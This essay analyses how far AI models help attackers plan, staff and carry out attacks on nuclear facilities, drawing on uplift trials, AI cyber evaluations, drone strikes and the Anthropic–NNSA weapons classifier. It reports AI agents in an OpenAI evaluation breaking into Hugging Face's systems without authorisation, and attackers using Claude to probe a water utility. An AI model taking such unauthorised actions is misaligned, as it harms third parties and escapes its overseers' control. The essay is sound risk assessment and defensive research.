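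Suppose four friends want to move a piano to a fourth-floor flat. A language model can estimate the piano's weight, list the equipment to hire and put the steps in order. Turning the piano on a narrow landing without dropping it still takes tacit skill, which is ability gained by practice that written instructions do not fully convey. The friends also need the caretaker to unlock the service lift, and practice cannot give them that access.

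Most of the planning concerns that Lackner and Kara list are about information, such as analyses of past attacks, maps of supply chains and tailored messages to staff. None of these involves a model teaching anyone a physical skill. An attacker can also automate or buy skills, but AI does not help equally with both. Automation works best for computer tasks, such as having a model write code for someone who can't program. Buying a skill means finding an accomplice who has it and trusting them not to go to the police.

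The Frontier Model Forum also expects AI to help attackers with information. It suggests that models could reduce the expertise and resources needed to draw up a viable plan, and that attackers might use them to simulate scenarios and refine it. It also argues that physical barriers and mature security arrangements give the nuclear field more protection from AI-related risks than biosecurity or cybersecurity has.

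### Mistakes a planner cannot see

The friends' plan may assume that the lift can carry a piano. A professional mover would check the weight limit first, but the friends might not think to, and the plan reads equally well whether or not the lift can take the weight. The people who most need a model's help are often the least able to notice its mistakes.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result among novices in a laboratory. Those with language models submitted their first requests for materials sooner than those with only the internet. But the two groups requested the correct materials at about the same rate, because the models often recommended the wrong ones.

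A group planning an attack on a guarded site doesn't get the feedback that a novice in a laboratory does, where mistakes eventually cause experiments to fail and the novice can try again. If the group asked a model to simulate the attack, the simulation would include whatever the group had got wrong about the site. Confidence in a plan based on a false assumption could help the defenders if it commits the group to something an experienced criminal would have rejected.

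Experts catch more errors but need the model less. The biggest gains may therefore go to people between novice and expert, who know enough to question a plan but couldn't have written it alone. Nobody appears to have tested this for physical attacks.

### Four tasks that must all succeed

In a hypothetical attack, a group must complete four independent tasks to succeed. Two depend on information, and the group has a 30 per cent chance of completing each. One depends on tacit skill, with a 10 per cent chance, and one on access, with a 20 per cent chance. The group's overall chance is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.0018, or 0.18 per cent.

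If AI raises the chance of completing each information task to 90 per cent, the overall chance becomes 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.0162, or 1.62 per cent. That is about one attempt in 62, nine times as high as before. Even perfect information could raise it to at most 2 per cent, because the group completes both the skill task and the access task only 2 per cent of the time.

AI would make this group nine times as likely to succeed, but its attack would still fail more than 98 times in 100. An extra 1.44 percentage points is serious when the attack could cause a large release of radiation, but it is a much smaller change than "nine times" suggests to someone who doesn't know the starting point.

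A more experienced group would gain less. If it already had an 80 per cent chance of succeeding at each information task, its overall chance of success would rise by about a quarter, from 1.28 to 1.62 per cent.

Once AI has raised the chance of completing each information task to 90 per cent, the other two tasks matter more. Perfecting the information would add only 0.38 percentage points to the overall chance of success, while doubling the chance of completing the skill task would double the overall chance to 3.24 per cent. Likewise, an operator that halves the group's chance of gaining access halves its chance of success, however good the model is.

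The weakest assumption in the example is that the tasks stay the same. A good planner looks for a plan that demands less of the team. If a model found one in which the skill task had a 20 per cent chance of success instead of 10, the limit would rise from 2 to 4 per cent even though the team's skills hadn't improved. Better target selection could similarly improve the chance of gaining access. AI can therefore raise the limit indirectly if an easier route exists, which defence in depth is meant to prevent.

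### How good AI-assisted plans are

One of the best-known early tests is a 2024 RAND red-team study by Mouton, Lucas and Guest, in which small teams played the part of attackers planning biological attacks. Some teams used only the internet, while others also used a language model. Experts who assessed the plans found no statistically significant difference in their viability. The finding was reassuring at the time, but the models are now several generations old, so it is mainly of historical interest.

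A more recent study found a much larger effect on biology problems that people can solve at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices had up to 13 hours for the longest problems. Those with language models also did better than experts who had only the internet on three of the four problem sets that allowed a comparison.

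The models alone often did better than novices using them, so the novices evidently either didn't get the models' best answers or didn't recognise them. Researchers can mark answers to benchmark problems as right or wrong, but whether a plan for a physical attack works depends on how guards and colleagues behave on the day. Benchmark accuracy therefore probably overstates how well a model would plan an attack.

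None of this work involved a protected industrial site, and participants in the nuclear scenario that Gupta and colleagues tested planned a smuggling journey. Frenos, a cybersecurity company, provided a closer comparison in October 2026. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) describes how the company's researchers asked ten models to plan cyberattacks on industrial systems, such as the software that monitors water treatment. They made 2,520 attempts to get a complete plan. The full study comprised 16,980 tests, most of them single decisions, according to the Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak (*Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*).

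The researchers gave each model a description of the target, the access the attacker already had, the possible actions and the objective. The model had to connect these into a sequence of steps, and the researchers checked whether the sequence would reach the objective in a simulation. Key4biz's *Come l'AI aiuta a pianificare attacchi cyber a reti elettriche e idriche*, an article from an Italian technology news site, gives this account of the method along with the separate results:

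| Models tested | Share of attempts that produced a successful plan |
|---|---|
| Three strongest frontier models | 92.9%, 91.9% and 89.5% |
| Three other frontier models | 31.9%, 18.8% and 17.9% |
| Best foreign open-weight model | 36.2% |
| Best US open-weight model | 5.2% |

Frenos has not named the models, which makes the wide spread in their scores hard to interpret. A low score could mean a model reasoned badly or refused to help. Yeni Şafak links the gap between commercial and open-weight models to differences in safeguards, but effective safeguards would lower the commercial models' scores, not raise them.

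Frenos also distinguished between finding a valid route at least once and finding it reliably. An attacker using the model that scored 36.2 per cent would get a failing plan nearly two times in three, which would be a serious problem mainly for someone who can't recognise a bad plan. Some plans omitted necessary steps or assumed privileges that the attacker did not have.

The results for the three strongest models suggest that the 90 per cent in the four-task example is plausible for one kind of information task, putting known facts in the right order. But the researchers had already supplied the facts and the initial access, which are two of the hardest things for an attacker on a nuclear facility to get. Operators isolate critical control systems, and RAND's 2004 study found little public information that would help with planning. The test also covered cyberattacks, whose steps are easier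 to simulate than those of a physical attack.

The results also call for caution because Frenos is a security company and may benefit commercially from alarming findings. Independent researchers would need to know which models it tested before they could repeat the work. The results could also understate what models can do. Harry Thomas, the company's co-founder, told reporters that the researchers used a relatively simple setup and that more capable tools might have improved the models' performance, though the study did not measure by how much.

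Yeni Şafak mentions a case with a similar gap between planning and access. In January, attackers used Claude to identify monitoring interfaces at a Mexican water utility, then failed to breach its operational controls. One case can't show how often this happens, and a nuclear plant is usually much better protected than a water utility.

In a large attack, a plan can also fail because the attackers can't organise enough people to carry it out. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* examines a hypothetical attack that causes $100 billion in damage, which it estimates would take a blackout affecting around 100 million people for roughly a week. Attackers seemed to be held back by the operational capacity needed to coordinate different capabilities against dozens to hundreds of targets, rather than by any single narrow technical bottleneck.

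This obstacle would be much smaller in an attack on one nuclear facility, because there is only one target. Some of it would remain, because several people acting at once still have to follow the plan and stay coordinated when something goes wrong.

### When novices have to do the work

Tests of written plans don't measure the part of attack planning that depends on practice. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a small pilot study, distinguishes "knowledge-based uplift" from "real uplift", which also includes an AI system's ability to pass on the tacit knowledge that people usually take years to acquire.

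Hong and colleagues ran the largest public trial of this kind. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience attempted five tasks that together modelled how to make a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone worked in a fully equipped laboratory, received safety training but no technical instruction, and could try each task as often as they liked. Staff judged the results without knowing which group had produced them.

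Four of the people with models (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the people without them (6.6 per cent). The difference was not statistically significant. The models ran without the safety classifiers that developers use to block dangerous requests, so those classifiers cannot explain the result.

Too few people finished for the trial to give a precise estimate of the effect. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models cutting the success rate to about a quarter or raising it more than two and a half times. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without models and 40.4 per cent with them. At the rates they observed, they had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

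Active Site, which ran the trial, writes in its commentary *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that the main result gives "some confidence" that there was no large effect. The numbers support that conclusion but not a much stronger one.

Other results suggest that the models helped somewhat. People who had them did better on four of the five tasks. In growing living cells, 68.8 per cent of them succeeded, against 55.3 per cent of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. They also reached 21 of the 22 tracked intermediate steps at a higher rate. An analysis that the researchers added afterwards combined the tasks and estimated that the models made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

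Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. This fits the idea that people learn some physical skills better by watching than by reading. Over the eight weeks, participants with models came to doubt more that the models were helping them, while those without models grew more convinced that having one would have helped.

The trial also counts against treating tacit skill as a firm barrier. More than half of the participants without AI models succeeded in growing cells, which specialists had expected to be difficult because people traditionally learn it from a mentor. With enough time, equipment and attempts, some novices can teach themselves a skill that seems to need years of training.

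The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has more worrying findings. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports the institute's finding that non-experts using AI models are almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus as those using only the internet. The institute also says its internal studies found that novices with a language model "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks", which goes beyond the information work of writing a protocol.

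That claim is weaker than it may seem, because novices in Hong and colleagues' trial also succeeded at some hard tasks with only the internet. To show uplift, the institute would need evidence that novices with models succeed more often than similar people without them. Its claim is still worth taking seriously, partly because models have become good at helping people troubleshoot failed experiments. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* rates the best models up to 90 per cent better than human experts at this. A novice who can ask what went wrong after each attempt may learn faster, and newer models may teach better than those of mid-2025. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

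Laboratory skills are of no direct use against a guarded site, but the pattern in the trial may carry over. Models improved written answers much more than they increased the number of people who completed the physical work. The trial's conditions were also more generous than those an attacker would face. Participants were given the laboratory and materials and could fail repeatedly without consequences, whereas an attacker has to obtain access and equipment and usually gets only one attempt at the site. However, a group that recruits people with relevant training already has much of the skill it needs, so a model's limited ability to teach physical skills would hardly slow it down.

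The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, was one of the trial's two funders, and each funder had a representative on the advisory board. Hong and colleagues state that the funders had no authority over the trial's design or conduct. They also registered their main measure of success before the trial began, which made it harder to switch to a more convenient one later. But the Forum also paid for the 2025 meetings on nuclear security, so the trial and the meetings are not entirely independent sources of reassurance.

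### Persuading someone who already has access

Of everything an attack requires, a language model seems least able to supply access. But some people at a nuclear facility already have access, and a model can write to them. Lackner and Kara warn that AI could help attackers draw sensitive information from staff or recruit an insider in a key role. The Frontier Model Forum thinks AI's ability to manipulate people could be particularly useful for identifying and exploiting potential insiders. Since insiders were involved in nearly every documented case of nuclear theft or sabotage, even modest help with recruitment could matter more than a much better plan.

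A deceived employee doesn't know they are helping an attacker, so they are likely to do only what seems innocent and may stop as soon as something looks odd. A recruited employee knows what the request is for and can help more than once. Deception is therefore more likely to provide information, while recruitment can provide access.

In the four-task example, suppose a willing insider raises the chance of gaining access from 20 to 60 per cent. If AI has already raised the information tasks to 90 per cent, the group's overall chance becomes 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.6, or 4.86 per cent, well above the earlier limit of 2 per cent. The insider might also know enough to raise the information tasks to 90 per cent without any AI. The model would then add nothing to the plan and would have contributed only by helping to recruit the insider.

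There is good evidence that AI can persuade people, but not that it can persuade employees to help attack their own workplace. Bengio and colleagues report that in experiments, AI-generated content can be as effective as human-written content at changing people's beliefs, but that documented real-world use of AI for manipulation was not yet widespread. A volunteer who changes their mind about a political question risks very little, whereas an employee who helps with an attack risks prison and endangers colleagues and perhaps family living nearby. An AI model that persuades as well as a person might still fail to recruit an employee nearly every time.

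AI could make up for a low success rate by contacting many people cheaply, as it does in ordinary fraud. That works less well at a nuclear facility, where few employees are useful and any of them may report the approach. Suppose each employee has a 1 per cent chance of agreeing to help and a 20 per cent chance of reporting the approach, and otherwise ignores it. If a group contacts employees one at a time until somebody agrees or reports it, its chance of finding a recruit first is 1 ÷ (1 + 20), or about 4.8 per cent, even with an unlimited number of people to contact.

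If AI tripled the chance that an employee agrees, the group's chance would rise to 3 ÷ 23, or about 13 per cent. If employees also became twice as likely to report an approach, the group's chance would fall to 3 ÷ 43, or about 7 per cent. But a more convincing approach might arouse less suspicion, and if the reporting rate fell to 10 per cent instead, the group's chance would be 3 ÷ 13, or about 23 per cent. Experiments on persuasion mostly measure whether people change their minds, but a recruiter's chances depend just as much on how many of those who refuse report the approach.

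## Execution: whether AI opens new modes of attack

The specialists at the 2025 meetings expected AI to help attackers least in carrying out the attack itself. According to Lackner and Kara, the main reason is that an attacker will probably need physical access to complete an attack on the highest-risk facilities.

The specialists also thought AI was unlikely to produce entirely new modes of attack. This could be true even if their first claim is wrong. If AI greatly improved a familiar kind of attack, execution would become a bigger source of uplift than they expected, without any new mode appearing. Something close to this has been happening with cyberattacks since the meetings.

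### Why access limits a model's help

A language model produces text, images, code and commands to other software. These outputs cannot physically remove material from a guarded building, and a team that has set off an alarm has little time to ask for advice. The argument that a model adds little during an attack is strongest for theft, because a thief has to reach the material and then leave with it.

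The argument that an attacker needs physical access is weaker for sabotage. A saboteur has to affect the systems that prevent a release, but could conceivably do so without being in the same room. Lackner and Kara allow for this by writing that physical access is "likely" to be necessary, and they limit the claim to the highest-risk facilities.

They note that a model could write code for a cyberattack and, during the attack, falsify data to mislead staff or hide what the attacker is doing. The false data would probably delay detection, but the attacker would still need access to the facility's systems.

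### The argument that AI changes the attack itself

NTI argues in its February 2026 paper on the IAEA's recommendations that AI worsens the existing dangers from cyberattacks and drones. NTI expects more sophisticated intrusions, disinformation campaigns aimed at facilities or their operators, and automated drone swarms that overwhelm existing defences. It adds that hardly anyone anticipated such developments when the IAEA issued the current recommendations in 2011.

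Of these, the swarm is the best candidate for a new mode. One person can't steer dozens of drones at once, so software that coordinated them would let a crew do something it could not do unaided. But armed forces with enough operators can already launch many drones together, and for them AI mainly reduces the number of people an attack needs. NTI does not cite a swarm attack on a nuclear facility to support the point. It credits a paper by Lackner with helping to launch its own work, so the two documents are less opposed than their wording suggests.

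Mauro Miedico, who directs the UN Counter-Terrorism Centre, sounds more alarmed. In *Nuclear terror threat ‘has never been so high’* (Lennon, 2026), he says that terrorist groups have recruited experts, including AI specialists, and that terrorists have used drones in attacks. He thinks this may make launching a dirty bomb by drone more feasible for them.

His example is outside the 2025 judgement, which did not cover dirty bombs, and he does not explain what AI would contribute to it. He also says there has been no nuclear terrorism so far, and Lennon describes the probability as low, so the threat could be higher than ever and still be low. Miedico was among the officials urging more states to join the convention against nuclear terrorism, which some 66 countries have not yet joined, so he had a reason to stress the urgency.

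One practical test of whether a mode of attack is new to a facility is whether defending against it would require a kind of protection the facility has never had. If the facility would only need more guards, faster software updates or closer checks on staff, the attack is a stronger form of an old mode. By this test, drones were a new mode for sites that relied on fences and gates, and would have been even without AI.

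### Drones and the strike near Barakah

On 17 May 2026 a drone hit an electrical generator at the Barakah nuclear power plant in the United Arab Emirates, outside the inner security perimeter. According to the Arms Control Association's *Drone Strike on UAE Nuclear Plant Raises Concerns* (2026), the strike started a fire, but nobody was hurt and radiation levels remained normal. One reactor lost outside power, and operators relied on emergency diesel generators for about 24 hours. No earlier military attack was known to have cut outside power to an operating commercial reactor.

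The Emirati defence ministry said two of three drones had been intercepted, according to the Stimson Center's *Nuclear Security News and Member Updates Roundup, May and June 2026* (2026). The ministry later said all three had come from Iraq, which pointed to Iran-backed militias. Two days after the attack, no group had claimed responsibility, according to the Associated Press' *UAE says drones that targeted Barakah nuclear power plant came from Iraqi territory* (2026).

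Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said there was a presumption about the origin but no certainty, according to the Abu Dhabi newspaper The National (2026). The United Nations' press summary of the Security Council's emergency meeting, *Disaster Narrowly Averted in United Arab Emirates*, is firmer and refers to "Iranian drones".

None of these accounts mentions AI. That is weak evidence that the attackers did not use it, since early reports of a military strike seldom cover a drone's software, and outsiders would be unlikely to know if the attackers had asked a language model for help with planning. But a drone can reach a large, fixed site without AI, so there is no need to assume that the attackers used it, and the Barakah attack supports warnings about drones rather than about AI.

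The strike does matter for the argument about physical access, because whoever launched the drone damaged equipment at a nuclear plant without sending anyone to the site. The damage fell far short of causing a release, and the backup power supply worked, as defence in depth is meant to ensure. According to the Arms Control Association, Grossi warned the Security Council that a direct strike on a reactor or a spent fuel facility could cause a "very high release of radioactivity".

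An attacker with military weapons can therefore carry out some acts of sabotage without physical access. Lackner and Kara mostly had non-state groups in mind, and a militia with military drones in a regional war is somewhere between a terrorist group and a state. In June, a drone also partly destroyed a container reception building at a spent fuel storage site near Chornobyl, in Ukraine. The Stimson Center roundup attributes the strike to Russia. Radiation again stayed within normal limits, and the summary does not mention AI. Both strikes happened during wars, when an attacker doesn't need AI to find a motive or a weapon.

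### What cyber tests have shown since the 2025 meetings

Cyberattacks are the part of execution that AI can carry out itself, and models have improved at them faster than forecasters expected. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures this partly by the length of the tasks a model can complete, based on the time a human expert would need. In November 2025, a month after the second of the two main nuclear meetings, it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the figure to 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that two newer models then did substantially better than even the faster trend predicted.

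AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released shortly before the October meeting, would succeed four times out of five at cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. Under the same limits, Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from spring 2026, completed all six of AISI's longest tasks every time, each of which AISI estimates would take an expert eight hours or more. The difference is striking even though there are very few tasks and AISI has timed only a handful of people on them.

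Those tasks are self-contained exercises, so AISI also built simulated networks to test whether models can sustain a whole attack. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a company's network and requires 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a person about 20 hours. In April 2026, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.

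In May, a newer version of the same model finished in 6 of 10 attempts. Ten attempts are too few to be sure how much of the increase was real, because two equally good models with success rates of about 45 per cent would differ by three or more successes roughly a quarter of the time. But OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also finished in 3 of 10 attempts, so success was not limited to one model.

AISI's other simulation, "Cooling Tower", is more relevant to nuclear operators. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes it as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Mythos Preview failed it in April because it got stuck in the office-computing sections, so the failure showed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment. In May, the newer version became the first model to complete the simulation, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

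The simulations are much easier to attack than a real plant because the model starts with access to the network, nobody is defending it, and the model faces no penalty for setting off an alarm. They therefore leave out the detection and response that a nuclear facility relies on to stop an attack. For this reason, AISI declined to say whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems.

OpenAI made a stronger claim about its own model in September. In OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in its safety framework. It had first treated a model as High, the level below, in February. A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

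- It can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, real-world critical systems and develop working ways to exploit them, without human intervention.
- It can devise and carry out new strategies for complete cyberattacks on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

Meeting one condition is enough for the designation. OpenAI's explanation of it is about finding and exploiting unknown flaws, which corresponds to the first condition. The second sounds like inventing new modes of attack. The company adds that the model would need "the right tools and access". None of the evidence OpenAI describes concerns the control systems of a nuclear plant.

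The designation is OpenAI's own assessment, though a company has little to gain from exaggerating a danger that forces it to delay a product and restrict access. Some outside evidence comes from Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on attacks against current commercial software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14 to 63 per cent on the easy challenges and from 15 to 30 per cent on the medium ones, so Astra still failed most of the medium challenges. Irregular had not planted any weaknesses for the models to find, which makes the test more realistic than most.

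### Why an office network differs from a plant's controls

Nuclear plants deliberately separate the information technology network, which handles administration such as email and personnel records, from the operational technology network, which runs the reactor and its equipment. Someone who breaks into the administrative network may be able to read or change its records, but can't control the reactor from there unless the two networks are connected.

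The 2019 cyberattack on India's Kudankulam nuclear power plant shows why the difference matters. In June 2026 NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, reported that the plant had detected the intrusion in its administrative network and that the control systems were unaffected because they were isolated. The malware was designed to collect information, not to cause immediate damage.

NTI describes the same attack as aimed at "mission-critical" systems, which sounds much worse, but does not name the systems. NDTV's account is more specific and fits what the National Academies committee found about publicly reported breaches, so it is probably more reliable, although an attack can be aimed at important systems without reaching them.

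The January 2026 attack on a Mexican water utility, in which the attackers used Claude, followed a similar course. The model apparently helped them find and understand things, as the specialists expected, but the attack failed when they had to take control of equipment. Published accounts don't show whether the utility's defences stopped the attackers or the attackers lacked skill. A more capable model might have done better.

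Invented numbers show how much depends on the separation between a plant's office network and its control systems. Suppose an intruder has a 10 per cent chance of taking over the office network and then a 1 per cent chance of getting from there to the control systems, which makes the overall chance 0.1 per cent. If AI raises the first chance to 60 per cent, the overall chance rises to 0.6 per cent, and even certain success against the office network would raise it only to 1 per cent. If AI raises the first chance to 60 per cent and the second to 5 per cent, the overall chance is 3 per cent. The plant's safety depends mainly on the second chance, but results on simulated office networks are mostly about the first.

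NDTV points to Stuxnet, malicious software that got into isolated systems in Iran's uranium enrichment programme and disrupted physical processes there. Many people believe Israel was behind it. Researchers discovered Stuxnet in 2010, long before today's language models.

Isolation may also become harder to maintain. According to NDTV, designers intend new small modular reactors to be more automated, and operators could run some of them remotely. Remote operation requires a connection that older plants can do without.

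### A cheaper old mode

So far, AI has reduced the time and skill that cyberattacks require, but by the practical test above it has not created a new mode of attack. States could already sabotage nuclear equipment through computers without AI, as Stuxnet's makers did. The protection a facility needs is also familiar: isolation, monitoring and prompt repair of known flaws.

Reducing the expert labor an attack requires can still change who attacks. If a model can do unattended what takes an expert 20 hours, groups without an expert can attempt it, and groups with one can attempt it more often. The models needed for this are also becoming more widely available. In July 2026, AISI reported that open-weight models trailed the best models in cyber tests by less than in 2025, when the gap was six to ten months. It cautioned that the smaller gap did not indicate whether open-weight models would match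 the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

The ranking of the phases has held up less well than the prediction about modes. In 2025 it was reasonable to treat AI as mainly a source of information for attackers. A model that can complete dozens of steps on a network by itself can execute an attack as well as provide information for one, so there is no longer a good reason to expect the least uplift in execution for attacks that take place entirely on computers. The original reasoning still holds for a physical attack on a guarded site, because none of the 2026 results involves getting a person past a guard.

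The closest thing to a new mode of attack is an attack that no person decided on. In July 2026, AI agents taking part in an OpenAI cyber evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved. OpenAI now plans for two separate dangers: people who misuse its models, and models that take unauthorised actions without a malicious user. The 2025 meetings covered only misuse, and their three phases begin with an attacker who wants something from a nuclear facility. An AI agent acting on its own would be a new kind of attacker, but it would still be carrying out a cyberattack and would face the same isolated control systems.

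### What would refute the judgement

The specialists predicted what was most likely, so a single surprising case would not strictly prove them wrong, though it could be strong evidence against them. Their prediction about modes of attack would fail if AI enabled an attack that nobody could sensibly describe as an assault, an insider's act, a cyberattack or a drone strike, and that even a well-funded state could not have carried out without AI. A coordinated drone swarm might qualify if it did something that no number of human operators could do.

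The argument about physical access would fail if a group without inside help or military weapons caused a serious release at a well-protected plant entirely through the plant's computers. Investigators would then have to establish whether the group could have succeeded without AI. That could be difficult if the group had run an open-weight model on its own machines, because no company would have a record of the conversations.

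Another break-in to a plant's office network, another drone strike in a war, or a higher score on an undefended simulation would not refute either claim. A more informative experiment would compare how often similar teams, with and without a frontier model, reach the controls of a realistic, actively defended industrial network. If the teams with the model succeeded much more often, and this gain was larger than AI's gain in planning, the ranking would be wrong for cyberattacks. AISI is adding active defences to its simulations, but such an experiment would also need human teams working without AI for comparison.

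## What AI developers can test and block

A developer can measure a model's cyber skill by building a practice network and checking whether the model gets through its defenses. The model's ability to choose a facility and plan an attack on it is harder to test, because people outside the nuclear sector usually can't tell whether its answers are right.

### Why a realistic test is hard to build

To test whether its model helps people find the weakest of ten nuclear sites, a developer needs volunteers working with and without the model, the public record of each site, and a correct answer to grade their answers against. The volunteers and the public record are easy to get. The correct answer is a ranking of real facilities by weakness, which states keep secret for good reason. If a government supplied that ranking, the developer would hold a document more dangerous than most things the test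 could produce.

The Frontier Model Forum points out that secrecy also makes it hard to set a meaningful risk threshold. A model that picks the weakest of ten invented sites 70 per cent of the time might be a serious danger or hardly matter. Developers can't tell which, because they don't know how well attackers choose without the model or how much weaker some real facilities are than others.

The other difficulty is that each piece of information an attacker needs is harmless by itself. In biology and chemistry, some knowledge is dangerous on its own, so testers can check whether a model provides it. The Forum finds it hard to identify equivalent knowledge in nuclear security, where the danger comes from getting past a particular site's protection. An attacker's early requests also look like ordinary research. A journalist comparing the safety records of several plants or a resident worried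 about a new reactor nearby could begin with the same questions as an attacker choosing a target.

Testing with invented facilities would avoid the secrecy problem. A developer could write public records for ten fictional sites, plant clues that one of them is weaker, and measure how much more often people find it with the model than without it. The Forum lists tests that use no sensitive information among its goals for future work. However, the developer would plant these clues to be found, while a real site's records may contain no such clues, or misleading ones. The test would therefore be better for comparing a new model with the previous one than for measuring how much either would help a real attacker.

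The Forum also suggests that focusing on testing the security of facilities may make more sense than focusing on testing models, since access to material is the main obstacle. This conclusion is convenient for an association of AI developers, but there is also a practical argument for it. An operator knows its own weaknesses, so it can judge whether a model has found one. However, an operator can't easily warn a developer before release that a new model is much better than the last at finding such weaknesses.

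### Why weapons are easier to test for

Tests for help with nuclear weapons face the same secrecy, so Anthropic turned to an agency that holds the secret information, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after the country's nuclear weapons within the US Department of Energy. In April 2024, NNSA experts began trying to get dangerous information out of Claude 3 Sonnet. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. The NNSA later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the same way.

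This arrangement suits weapons because the physics is the same everywhere and doesn't change, so experts at a single agency can judge answers from any number of models, year after year. Knowledge of how facilities are protected, by contrast, is scattered among operators and regulators in many countries, and it goes out of date whenever an operator changes its security. A national regulator could perhaps assess a model's answers about its own country's sites, but not about sites elsewhere.

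### The classifier that Anthropic and the NNSA built

After a year of this testing, Anthropic and the NNSA moved on to detection. In August 2025 they announced a classifier, an AI system that sorts content into categories. Anthropic says it separates conversations that suggest nuclear weapons development from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy.

The NNSA first wrote a list of warning signs, classified at a level that let it share the list with Anthropic. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier, then generated hundreds of artificial prompts, some concerning and some harmless, and ran them through it. The NNSA checked whether the results matched the expected labels, and Anthropic refined the classifier and repeated the process. Because the prompts were artificial, the agency didn't have to reveal secrets and the company didn't have to hand over its users' conversations.

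In preliminary testing, the classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the weapons prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2 per cent of its labels were correct.

If every error was a missed weapons prompt, then the 5.2 per cent of weapons prompts that were missed equal 3.8 per cent of all prompts, so weapons prompts made up about 73 per cent of the test. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the total at more than 300 prompts, which would leave only about 80 harmless ones. No false alarms in 80 prompts is a good result, but it is statistically compatible with a true false alarm rate of up to nearly 4 per cent.

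Real traffic is very different from that test, because hardly anyone who asks about nuclear matters is developing a weapon. If 100 in a million conversations on nuclear subjects were concerning, a classifier that caught 95 per cent of them and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the rest would produce 95 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones. Fewer than one alarm in 100 would be real. With a false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, about one alarm in twelve would be real.

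Anthropic found false alarms after it began using the classifier on part of Claude's traffic. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier flagged conversations that were only about those events. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, identified them as harmless. The company says the classifier performed well on real conversations but gives no error rate for them. As an example of success, it reports that the classifier caught Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know it was running. That is a fair test of whether the classifier works outside the laboratory, though the testers' prompts were deliberately concerning.

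Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) describes the tool as distinguishing a scientist asking about reactors from a spy seeking weapons secrets. But the tool classifies conversations and cannot directly identify who is typing.

Anthropic's description of the classifier doesn't mention attacks on facilities. The list of warning signs isn't public, so it may include some that bear on theft or sabotage. But the company designed the classifier to allow conversations about nuclear energy, including how a power plant works, so it probably offers little protection against target selection in particular.

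The method might still work for facilities. A regulator could write a general list of warning signs of an attack and let developers build a classifier from it. The list would have to be specific enough to distinguish attackers from journalists without revealing what is sensitive about any real site. The NNSA evidently found a suitable level of detail for weapons, but nobody has publicly shown that one exists for facilities.

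### What the companies' published rules cover

Anthropic's main safety policy has become less explicit about nuclear risk. In May 2025, Anthropic still set thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, with stronger safeguards for any model that crossed them. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, which discusses the February 2026 version, mentions thresholds only for chemical and biological weapons. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July also sets weapons thresholds only for chemical and biological weapons.

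System cards, the documents that developers publish about a new model's abilities and safeguards, have followed the policy. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.5 has a section on radiological and nuclear risks, and its February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 still has a heading that includes them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, from September, list chemical and biological evaluations but no nuclear ones.

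Anthropic may still be working on the risk, since its separate Frontier Compliance Framework, published to meet a legal requirement, covers radiological and nuclear threats. A developer can also keep safeguards in place without running dedicated tests. For Opus 5, Anthropic did no dedicated chemical weapons testing with experts but continued to monitor for chemical risks and block some content. But outsiders can't tell from the recent system cards alone how the newest models perform on nuclear questions.

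The policy's definition of catastrophe may partly explain the omission. Anthropic uses the term for harms such as existential threats or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems, and its higher weapons threshold covers events at least as bad as the COVID-19 pandemic. Sabotage of one nuclear plant could cause a national disaster that falls well short of that scale.

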